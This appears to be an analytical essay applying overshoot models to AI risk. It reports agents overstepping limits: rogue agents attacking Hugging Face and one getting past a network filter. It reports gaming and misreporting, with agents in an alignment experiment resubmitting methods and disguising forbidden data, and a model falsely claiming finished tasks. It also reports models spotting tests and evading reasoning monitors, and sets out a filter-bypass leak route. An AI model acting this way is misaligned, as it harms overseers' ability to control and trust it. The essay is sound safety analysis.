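The dates of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face come mainly from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026) and, for the first pause, Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026).

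| Date in 2026 | Days since the attack began | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | 0 | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | 5 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | 9 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 18 August | 38 | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 20 September | 71 | An agent in another training run gets past a network filter and contacts an outside chatbot |
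| By 25 September | 76 | OpenAI says it will pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |

Identifying the attacker took nine days, which is quick, but the victim had gone public before OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 1,200 of the agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board.

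The delay may have been longer than 38 days, depending on what counts as an effective response. The first pause covered only one kind of training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company also held back its largest planned training run, but only until 28 August. Three weeks later another agent escaped. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) attributes the wider pause to this escape, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Either way, if an effective response is one that stops agents escaping, OpenAI still didn't have one after 71 days.

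Anthropic took longer to discover a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). That three-month gap is most of a doubling time.

### From proposal to law

Laws take much longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, a little over 39 months later. ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had not covered. Those rules began to apply in August 2025. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus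 on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The last of these duties will apply more than seven years after the Act was proposed.

*The closing window for AI governance*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites the Act as a case of rules that take years while the technology changes in months, and adds that the Act will be hard to amend. That is true of its main text, but *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) notes that regulators can change some provisions and rely on outside standards and a code of practice, which are easier to update.

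The AI Act is an unusually large law that 27 countries had to negotiate, so it isn't typical. New York's RAISE Act covers only the developers of frontier models, the most capable ones. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026), legislators introduced it in March 2025 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 22 months later. Executive orders are faster still, but they are easier to undo. President Biden signed one on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

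### The delay in doublings

A quantity with doubling time d grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) during a delay of T before anyone acts. The table applies this rule to METR's time horizon.

| Delay | Example | Growth at a 7-month doubling time | Growth at a 4-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 days | Hugging Face attack to the announcement of a pause | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | A round figure for comparison | 3.3 times | 8 times |
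| 22 months | New York's RAISE Act | 9 times | 45 times |
| 39 months | EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 50 times | 900 times |

At the 89-day doubling time in METR's January figures, capability would grow 17 times during a 12-month delay. If the doubling time itself were shrinking, the rule would understate the growth. For example, if the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10 percent less time than the one before, capability would grow about 10.5 times in a year instead of 8.

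The figures show how much longer a task AI could do by the end of the delay if the trend continued and nothing restrained it. They do not measure how much more dangerous AI would be, and they show an overshoot only if capability was already at the limit when the delay began. The EU started its law in 2021, when the models were far weaker, and a slow response that starts early enough can still arrive in time. The last row is best read as a projection for a similar law started today. Even then, a few years of data do not justify assuming that the trend would hold for another 39 months.

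The calculation also treats control capacity as fixed. If control capacity instead doubled every twelve months while capability doubled every four, the ratio of capability to control capacity would double every six months, and a year's delay would multiply it by four instead of eight. The twelve-month figure is invented, and nobody has a measure of control capacity that could replace it.

### Companies that stopped before anyone made them

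The table's first row supports doubts about the overshoot argument. In Hutchinson's equation, a delay of less than half a doubling time causes no overshoot, and a 38-day delay is about a third of a doubling time at the four-month rate.

Other developers besides OpenAI also held back. Anthropic halted its outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September. That month OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. No law forced any of these decisions. World3 does not include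 companies that notice a problem and stop, so these decisions are evidence that AI developers can behave differently from its simulated economy.

But the pauses were short, and a two-week pause in all progress would reduce capability by only about 8 percent at the four-month doubling rate. Withholding a model from the public also doesn't stop the company from using it. Anthropic's three unreleased models were among those that METR credited with speeding up the company's research, so the research loop may continue where fewer outsiders can see it. Companies also revise their promises. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

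### Warnings that come late or not at all

People at Hugging Face could respond quickly because someone had broken into a company's computers, which was an obvious sign of trouble. Much of what could go wrong with AI might give no such sign.

Experts have already failed to predict some changes. Developers watch for bad behaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This will catch less as models become able to work out more without writing it down. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that the time horizon for such unwritten reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, put that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the tests were nearly too easy for the model, but the forecast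 seems to have been off by years.

Experts also disagree about whether AI has crossed a warning threshold. Anthropic has promised extra security and monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company's August 2026 risk report said its models had not reached that threshold. METR then estimated that by October progress was about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks the threshold has probably been crossed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

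Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, describing the redactions as a way to avoid helping other AI developers. The investigation took 11 weeks, more than half a doubling time. An outside check of that depth probably couldn't be much faster, and the models METR examined were already helping to build the next ones.

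The systems under test may also distort the results. In November 2026 METR published an experiment in which AI investigators explored 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that can recognise an alignment test could behave well only during the test. A model might also misbehave in a scenario it takes for fiction when it would not do so in a real one. Either way, the test is a weaker guide to how the model will act outside it.

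The evidence on monitoring is more encouraging, though some of it is old. In August 2025 METR found that models from several companies struggled to get past monitors that read their reasoning. In 2026 METR tested how well models could shape that reasoning to follow instructions, which a model would need to do to hide something in it. A little extra training roughly tripled the average score across four models, from 2.9 to 8.8 percent, which is still low.

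Kolt and colleagues think the central difficulty is that by the time anyone understands what an AI system can do, it may be too late to intervene. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best at the beginning, when the evidence is poorest, and does little once the disease has spread. They want governments to have the means to act early and at scale, and to keep changing the rules as they learn more.

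Acting early on thin evidence will sometimes mean acting on a false alarm, and people may be less likely to believe a government the next time. One way to limit the damage is to agree in advance on a trigger and on what happens when a model reaches it. The years of negotiation, the slowest part of the delay, would then come before the warning. Detection and response could take weeks, as they did at OpenAI, but only if people can measure the trigger while the models are still changing.

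## What the limit would be in the case of AI

The limits in World3 are physical quantities, measured in hectares of farmland, tons of ores and fuels, and tons of a pollutant that nature can absorb each year. Experts may disagree about the numbers, but the load and the limit have the same unit, so anyone can understand the claim that a town puts twice as much waste into its river as the river can break down. People who say that AI capability is outgrowing control rarely name a unit for either.

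Three things could be the limit for AI, and each resembles something in World3.

| Possible limit | Closest thing in World3 | What slowing AI down would do |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed level of capability above which AI is dangerous | All the land that farmers could ever use | Postpone the crossing |
| Control capacity, which people build and can enlarge | Cultivated land, which farmers extend by clearing more | Give people time to raise the limit |
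| The rate at which institutions can absorb change | The pollution that nature can absorb each year | Keep the load within the limit, if the pace is slow enough |

### A fixed level of capability

The simplest candidate for the limit is a level of capability above which AI is dangerous, whatever precautions people take. Such a limit would fit the mathematics of overshoot, and AI would cross it at the same time whichever scale was used to measure capability. However, danger also depends on what a model can access and how good the defences are, as it did in the break-in at Hugging Face.

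*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) describes an AI agent that can send emails, query a database and browse the web. A filter checks its outgoing emails for sensitive information, but the agent can still leak this information by querying the database, writing the answer into a web address and opening that address in the browser, which the filter doesn't check. The same model would be much less dangerous without the browser.

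McCann, who works at the software company Mashin, compares the set of actions a system can take with the set its rules cover. The danger comes from actions that no rule covers, and adding rules about other things doesn't reduce it. He also cites Henry Rice's 1953 theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour complies with a policy. The theorem doesn't show that control must fail at some level of capability, because it holds for arbitrary programs of any era, including ones far simpler than an AI model. McCann avoids the problem by making every action a request that has to pass through a gate, which checks the request instead of trying to predict the program. The gate enforces whatever policy people give it, and he concedes that it can't make the policy a good one.

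There could still be a level of AI capability beyond which no precaution would work, as Yampolskiy believes of superintelligence. That level would be a fixed limit in World3's sense. But nobody knows where it would be, and experiments on today's systems mainly show which precautions work on those systems. Below that level, the limit depends on the precautions, which people can improve.

### The gap between capability and control

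Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, describes a limit that people can move. Each developer has a "capability frontier", the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a "safety range", the most powerful AI it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety research enlarges the range, risk evaluation shows where the range and the frontier are, and restraint stops the frontier from leaving the range.

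Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. Safety research is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a weak torch, and restraint is the patience to stand still until the slime is gone. He treats capability as one dimension for simplicity but says the idea extends to many, because the aim is to avoid unsafe regions. He adds that someone who thinks AI is safe by default might not draw a limit at all.

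Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the same comparison as a subtraction. They call the result the capability-control gap:

G(t) = capability(t) − control capacity(t)

Capability here means the things AI systems can do that have serious consequences in a particular setting. Control capacity covers only prevention. The ability to recover after a catastrophe is a separate quantity in this framework, although the same institutions may provide both.

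If capability rises faster than control capacity, G rises too. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this follows from the definition of G and is not evidence that capability is outpacing control. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the subtraction is shorthand until someone defines both in comparable terms. Converting two unrelated indices to scores between 0 and 1 would not make them comparable, because the result would still depend on how the assessor built and weighted each index. A single total could also hide a serious weakness in one safeguard behind improvements in others.

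Even with a common scale, the direction of G doesn't show whether AI is under control. Suppose control fails when G reaches zero. If capability rises from 20 to 40 in a year while control capacity rises from 100 to 110, G rises from −80 to −70, but the margin is still large. If capability is 90, control capacity is 60, and both rise by 10 a year, G stays at 30 and the situation is unsafe throughout. It would still be unsafe if G fell from 30 to 25.

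Exponential growth adds a trap that Sienicki and Sienicki don't discuss. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, capability starts at 10 and doubles every year, while control capacity starts at 100 and grows by 20 percent a year.

| Year | Capability | Control capacity | Gap | Capability as a share of control capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | −90 | 10% |
| 1 | 20 | 120 | −100 | 17% |
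| 2 | 40 | 144 | −104 | 28% |
| 3 | 80 | 173 | −93 | 46% |
| 4 | 160 | 207 | −47 | 77% |
| 5 | 320 | 249 | 71 | 129% |

The gap between control capacity and capability appears to get safer for two years, but capability passes control capacity about halfway through the fifth year. The share in the last column rises from the start, so it gives an early warning that the gap does not. The 2^(T/d) rule also uses this share.

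Sienicki and Sienicki suppose that some critical value of G marks the point where a given set of safeguards stops being adequate, but they don't claim to know that value. Reliability may decline gradually instead of failing at one point, and inadequate control would not necessarily lead to catastrophe. They also describe a "control lag", in which the time between important changes to AI systems is shorter than the time people need to assess a change and respond. The lag does no harm if existing safeguards cover the change, or if the developer waits to deploy it. It becomes a problem when developers keep deploying changes that nobody has had time to assess.

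### Reviewers' time

The choice of scale does matter when the limit is on how fast institutions can absorb change. Measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress has been steady, so institutions that could cope with one year's gain could cope with that pace indefinitely. Measured by METR's time horizon, the same progress adds more minutes each year than the year before, so any fixed rate of absorption would eventually be too slow. To avoid depending on the choice of scale, we can measure the work that AI creates for institutions and the time they have to do it.

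*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) defines a load and a limit for human review. The load is the number of submissions people have to check, multiplied by the time it takes to check each one properly. The limit is the number of hours reviewers have. Both are measured in reviewer hours, so we can say exactly when the load exceeds the limit.

The load already seems to be growing in fields where anyone can submit work. Scientists who adopted large language models increased their preprint output by 24 to 89 percent, depending on field and background. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received about 2.7 times as many applications as in the previous month, a surge that the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting. Overload can also lower the quality of review. Patent examiners who get fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to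 be valid.

Suppose the load grows by a fraction *g* each year, and the institution adds reviewers equal to a fraction *a* of its original staff each year. If it starts with *s* times as much capacity as it needs, the load exceeds its capacity after t* years, where

t* = [ln(s) + ln(1 + a t*)] / ln(1 + g)

Capacity enters the formula only through logarithms, while the load's growth rate determines the denominator. The exponential index for chromium has the same imbalance.

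If an office starts with four times the capacity it needs, its load grows by 30 percent a year, and it hires no one, the load exceeds its capacity after ln(4)/ln(1.3) = 5.3 years. The table shows what different changes would achieve.

| Change | Years until overload |
|---|---|
| None | 5.3 |
| Twice as many reviewers from the start | 7.9 |
| Ten times as many reviewers from the start | 14.1 |
| Hiring a tenth of the original staff every year | 7.4 |
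| Halving the growth of the load to 15 percent a year | 9.9 |
| Increasing the staff by 20 percent every year | 17.3 |
| Increasing the staff by 30 percent every year | Never |

Doubling the staff delays overload by 2.6 years, the time the load takes to double. Permanently removing 95 percent of the load would delay it by only 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate helps more than doubling the staff, but the office avoids overload for good only if its capacity grows as fast as the load. If a review load doubled every four months, as METR's time horizon has, doubling the number of reviewers would delay overload by only four months. Nobody has shown that the review load grows in step with the time horizon, so this example is only an illustration.

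Overloaded reviewers may also fail to notice that they are overloaded. Suppose an office gets 1,000 submissions, 50 of which contain a serious error, and its reviewers catch 40 of those errors. A year later it gets 2,000 submissions with 100 errors, and the hurried reviewers catch only 40 percent of them. They still find 40 errors, but they now miss 60 instead of 10. More accurate AI doesn't necessarily solve this. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

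Naito has not calibrated this theoretical model on any real institution. It covers only fields where errors have very serious consequences, no mechanical check can establish correctness, a person or organisation is accountable for mistakes, and anyone can submit work. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals meet these conditions. An AI company checking its own agents' work doesn't meet the last one, because it decides how much work the agents do and can stop them when reviewers fall behind. A company that fears its rivals may not stop them, but the overload then comes more from competition than from the limit the model describes.

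Naito's remedy is to cap how much each verified person can submit, make people wait longer if their submissions are unusually long or complex, and fix reviewers' working hours. In simulations, this delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring alone, but most of the advantage disappeared if people learned within about six years to evade the scoring of complex submissions. The fixed hours protect reviewers whatever happens, but if demand keeps growing, the office must turn work away or let the queue grow.

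Review time is the easiest of the three limits to measure, but review is only part of what institutions do. Courts and regulators also have to decide on new rules, and workers have to learn new jobs, and no one has measured those in hours. When the limit is exceeded, review gets shallower gradually, and an institution could recover if the load fell, so exceeding the limit isn't a catastrophe in itself.

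### Control capacity that grows with capability

The table's last row illustrates the strongest objection to treating any of this as a limit, which is that an office could increase its capacity by 30 percent a year if AI did more and more of the reviewing. Naito answers that someone must check the AI reviewer too, as long as a person is accountable for the result. That is fair, but occasionally checking a reliable tool takes much less time than doing all its work. The Sussex group made a similar objection to World3, and here AI itself is the technology that raises the limit.

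Safety research is the most important case. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents they built outperformed people at researching how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran a larger experiment through Anthropic's fellowship programme, published in August as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They tested whether AI agents could find training methods that stop other models from misbehaving. They studied ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), obeying disguised harmful requests, and claiming certainty without grounds. Each had three to five public benchmarks.

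For each kind of misbehaviour, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it and submitted the code to a monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the result and posted it for all five agents to see. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on benchmark data.

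A method's score is how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closes. Raising a model from 60 to 90 percent on a benchmark, for example, closes 75 percent of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on just one benchmark scored zero overall. They also excluded methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

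The agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the misbehaviour, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten misbehaviours, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

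For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. The agents beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

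The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it because some attempts score well by luck. On deception, the agents' methods closed 85 percent of the gap on average, compared with 20 percent for the human proposals. But the best human proposal came much closer to the agents' best, which Anthropic puts only 20 percent above it.

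The most relevant test for an overshoot argument used a weaker model to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions and, using about 2,400 training examples, closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The weaker model scored 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the stronger one 158, a difference of about seven weeks' progress at the recent rate. The result is encouraging if each model only has to help improve the next, but it is little evidence about models separated by a year or more.

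A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent, for cheating. Most of the agents responsible had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance, and some had disguised forbidden training data. The monitor caught them partly by reading their reasoning, which may not work on later models. Chen and colleagues also say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

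The study tested only failures that already have benchmarks, so its results don't cover misbehaviour that is too new or too rare to have one. It also did not check whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks. It first appeared on Anthropic's blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's narrower title describes it better.

The objection is therefore partly right, because AI can already enlarge one part of control capacity cheaply. But the experiment compares AI agents with people at one moment, so it doesn't show how fast that part is growing. Suppose that cutting the cost of labour from $150 an hour to $4 made control capacity 37 times as large. That is a generous assumption, because safety research also needs computing power and ideas worth testing. By the review formula, a load that doubles every four months would cancel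 out that one-off gain in about 21 months. To keep up for longer, the agents would have to go on improving.

The agents might improve more slowly at safety research than at capability research. Half-hour experiments on one processor let them try well over a hundred methods in two days. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an AI works on a task for days, and that observing them may take many long runs. If each run took two days, five agents could finish only five experiments in that time, while capability research would still get faster feedback.

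### Help that has to be right the first time

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, is the fullest reply to the hope that AI will enlarge the limit. Its argument requires only that people can't tell when the AIs' research is wrong, not that the AIs are malicious.

In one plan, each generation of AI agents helps make the next one safe. At every step, people and agents together estimate the probability that the next system is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If the estimate is high enough, the new system joins the workforce that assesses its successor.

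Some of this work, such as writing code for an experiment, has clear right answers. Other parts are what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where there is no clear standard and human judgment is systematically flawed. An example is deciding whether a model that behaves well in tests would also behave well when it could do serious harm, because nobody can safely put it in that situation to find out.

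Another is adding up evidence from many studies. Suppose ten tests each have a 10 percent chance of missing a hidden fault. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If they all have the same blind spot, the chance is 10 percent. AI agents that share the same training and data are likely to make the same mistakes, so a large body of their research could look much stronger than it is.

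Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find than human researchers' mistakes. Training rewards an agent for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a test file in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Current models overstate their work on hard problems. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 impossible coding tasks, the model falsely claimed in 29 percent of cases to have finished.

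Most sciences correct such errors over time, because later experiments or real-world failures expose them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment, the agents would have to get the judgment right the first time, because the error might be discovered only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

This is convincing for systems that could do irreversible harm, but too strong for weaker ones. OpenAI learned a good deal from the break-in at Hugging Face, and the damage was small. Developers can keep learning from failures while the failures stay small, and they would also have to establish during this period whether AI systems that do research can be trusted. If they wait until they need the help of those systems, they will have no safe way to check it.

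Chen and colleagues cite the same argument and chose to study failures that have benchmarks partly to avoid the problem. The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Chen and colleagues show that AI can do the part of safety research that people can check, while the other group argues that the rest may decide the outcome. If control capacity is only as good as its weakest essential part, rapid progress on deception benchmarks may not raise the limit at all, just as extra fertilizer doesn't help a field that lacks water.

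### Measuring which grows faster

Most available data are about capability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies and independent organisations also track whether automated research speeds up capability more than safety, and whether people can still oversee it. The proposed measures include how researchers divide their time, how much of the research budget goes on computing instead of staff, and how often AI systems try to subvert the work.

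Oversight red-teaming is the proposal closest to a direct measurement of control. A company instructs an AI system to sabotage the company's research, for instance by tampering with experiments, and checks whether its normal oversight catches the attempt. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that this mainly tests automated monitoring, not whether the people involved understand what the AI is doing. To test human reviewers, Naito suggests occasionally slipping known errors into the work they review and recording how many they find.

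Repeating such a test with every new model would show whether capability or control is growing faster, at least for sabotage. It would also get round the lack of a common scale by having the two sides compete, as chess ratings do. Suppose last year's oversight caught 90 percent of attempts by last year's model but catches only 60 percent of attempts by this year's. If an upgrade raises that to 80 percent, control has improved, but capability has grown faster.

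As with Elo ratings, we can treat the odds of catching an attempt as the ratio of the two sides' strengths. The new model lowered the odds from 9:1 to 1.5:1, so the saboteur became six times as strong. The upgrade raised them to 4:1, so oversight became about 2.7 times as strong. Capability therefore grew by a factor of 2.25 relative to control over the year, and the company could compare that with next year's figure.

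These numbers are invented. A real test would cover only the kinds of sabotage that someone had thought of. A model that recognised the test might hold back, which would make oversight look better than it is. Companies would also have to publish the results, or let outsiders run the tests, before anyone else could rely on them.

Even a perfect trend line would not show when to stop. *Comprehension Audits* notes that Chan and colleagues give no clear cut-off for when automation becomes excessive. Recent proposals for pacing AI set capability checkpoints or cap computing power, which restricts the load without measuring the limit. Catching 80 percent of sabotage attempts might be acceptable if the worst result is a spoiled experiment that can be rerun, but it would be far too low if a single missed attempt could do permanent damage.

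## What would have to erode for AI overshoot to end in collapse

Without erosion, an AI overshoot could end in recovery, as overshoot did in New England's sawmill industry. Developers would build a system they can't fully control, something would go wrong, and they would stop, repair the safeguards and carry on. Collapse requires either that rising capability itself reduces control capacity or that an accident does irreversible harm.

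A single failure would be enough to cause permanent harm, without any feedback loop. The capacity to control AI would erode more slowly, and there are four main proposals for how this could happen. People may lose the skills they hand over to AI, models may become harder to monitor, companies may lower their standards to keep up with rivals, and institutions may come to rely on AI too heavily to switch it off.

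In World3, most erosion starts only once the load is too high. These AI loops could start much earlier, because people lose skills and rearrange their work whenever they use AI, even if it is not yet dangerous. AI could therefore pass the limit partly because the limit had fallen.

### How fast control comes back

Whether erosion ends in collapse depends on how often people lose control capacity and how fast they rebuild it. Suppose an incident every six months destroys a fifth of the remaining capacity, and people then work steadily to restore it to its full level. The table shows where capacity settles in the long run.

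| Time people need to restore half of what is missing | Control capacity just before each incident |
|---|---|
| One month | 99.7% |
| One year | 67% |
| Five years | 26% |
| They never restore it | Falls towards zero |

In the top row, incidents and corrections alternate and nothing gets worse. The bottom row is a collapse. In the middle rows, control capacity never disappears but settles far below its full level, so if incidents come twice a year, a loss that takes five years to repair is not much better than a permanent one. These numbers are invented and based on a constant rate of incidents. If weaker control led to more incidents, the middle rows would be worse.

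### Skills that people hand over

As AI improves, people delegate more work to it and practise less. Their skills decline, which makes the AI look better by comparison, so they delegate even more. This reduces control capacity if the people losing skills are the ones who check the AI's work or would have to take over from it.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe the loop with two equations:

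dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

H is human skill and D is the share of work people delegate to AI, both between 0 and 1. K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H. The first equation adds what people learn from the work they still do and subtracts what they forget by delegating. In the second, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate. Four constants set the speed of learning (α), forgetting (β), switching to better AI (γ) and copying other people (δ). The last constant, ε, is a small ability to relearn from nothing, set at 0.01.

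When K is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes. People either keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or lose it all and delegate everything. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps at different values of K. Average skill stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, then fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They put the threshold at about 0.85, though it ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 under other settings. The name of the paradox comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

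To place real systems on this scale, Park and colleagues divided each AI model's score by an expert's score on four professional tests. The ratio averaged 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. If these ratios are right, the world crossed the threshold more than three years ago, though Park and colleagues say benchmarks may overstate what AI can do in real work.

The forgetting rates come from four published studies. The last column shows how long people who delegated everything would take to lose half their skill at the fitted rate.

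| Skill | Reported loss | Fitted rate (β) | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' exam results after using GPT-4 | 17% after 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | 15 sessions |
| Doctors' detection of growths in the bowel after using AI | 21% after 12 weeks | 0.02 per week | 35 weeks |
| Spatial memory of people who use GPS | About 30% after 3 years | 0.01 per month | 6 years |
| Airline pilots' awareness of their situation | 38% over about 20 years | 0.002 per month | 29 years |

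The evidence for these rates is thin. One rate can always be fitted to one number, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. They treat the 38 percent of pilots who failed basic tasks in a simulator as a 38 percent loss of skill. A larger test used school mathematics scores from 15 countries, with internet use standing in for delegation. The model fitted well, but the data can't show that the internet caused the decline in scores. Park and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the predicted threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

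They also claim that the loss is almost irreversible, and that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Their equation doesn't support this. If people stop using AI, D is zero and skill grows slowly at first, then faster, because learning builds on what people already know. Going from no skill to half of full skill takes about 4.6/α. The longer estimate, 1/(αε) or 100/α, assumes that people keep learning at the initial speed. In a separate test, cutting ε to a twenty-fifth of its value made recovery only 2.8 times as long, which fits the shorter estimate much better. So the model describes a slow recovery, if people can stop delegating.

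A loss that really is permanent needs a stronger assumption, which Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, makes explicit. Battu's model follows adaptive capacity, *z*, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems:

dz/dt = ηs z^γ (1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

Here *s* is how much people still explore by diagnosing problems and testing alternatives themselves. AI that supplies finished answers reduces it. η is how fast exploring builds capacity, and ρ is how fast capacity decays without it. The exponent γ (not the γ in the model above) is greater than 1, so people with little capacity rebuild it disproportionately slowly. Battu's reason is that an hour of practice achieves less when mentors, routines and background knowledge have gone.

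With Battu's illustrative numbers, high capacity becomes impossible to sustain once AI use passes 58 percent of its maximum. Cutting back afterwards may not help if capacity has already fallen too far. Capacity keeps falling if it is below about 5 percent of its full level when people give up AI entirely, or below about 29 percent when they only cut their use to half the maximum. A partial retreat is therefore much more likely to fail.

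Battu notes that with an exponent below 1, recovery would be smooth. So whether the loss is permanent depends on how hard it is to relearn a skill that is almost lost, and neither paper has data on that. Battu suggests an experiment in which groups reach the same level of AI use by different routes. If groups with a longer history of heavy use did worse on new problems without AI, and retraining closed the gap, that would be good evidence for the model.

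Practice is the obvious remedy. In simulations by Park and colleagues, with K at 0.90, requiring people to do one task in five without AI raised their long-run skill from 0.16 to 0.31, a 92 percent increase that still left them with less than a third of full skill. Two tasks in five raised it to 0.53. American aviation regulators already recommend more manual flying to maintain pilots' skills. The kind of AI matters too. Students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers did not get worse, and Battu expects AI that offers competing hypotheses to build capacity.

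Neither paper studied people who supervise AI systems. An AI company could test its reviewers without AI every few months and require them to practise, so this loss looks easier to prevent at a company than in society at large.

### Models that are harder to monitor

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning catch less as models learn to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This improvement therefore increases the load on oversight while reducing the load that oversight can handle.

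OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026), published the day GPT-6 Astra came out, that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its tests indicated that models of this class could evade this kind of monitoring under adversarial conditions. The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try to evade monitoring, so they are evidence of what it can do, not what it usually does.

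OpenAI also reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitoring flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as it had for the earlier model. This is encouraging, but a model that is harder to read could be flagged less often without behaving any better. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, and said it needs ways to audit a model that don't depend on its written reasoning.

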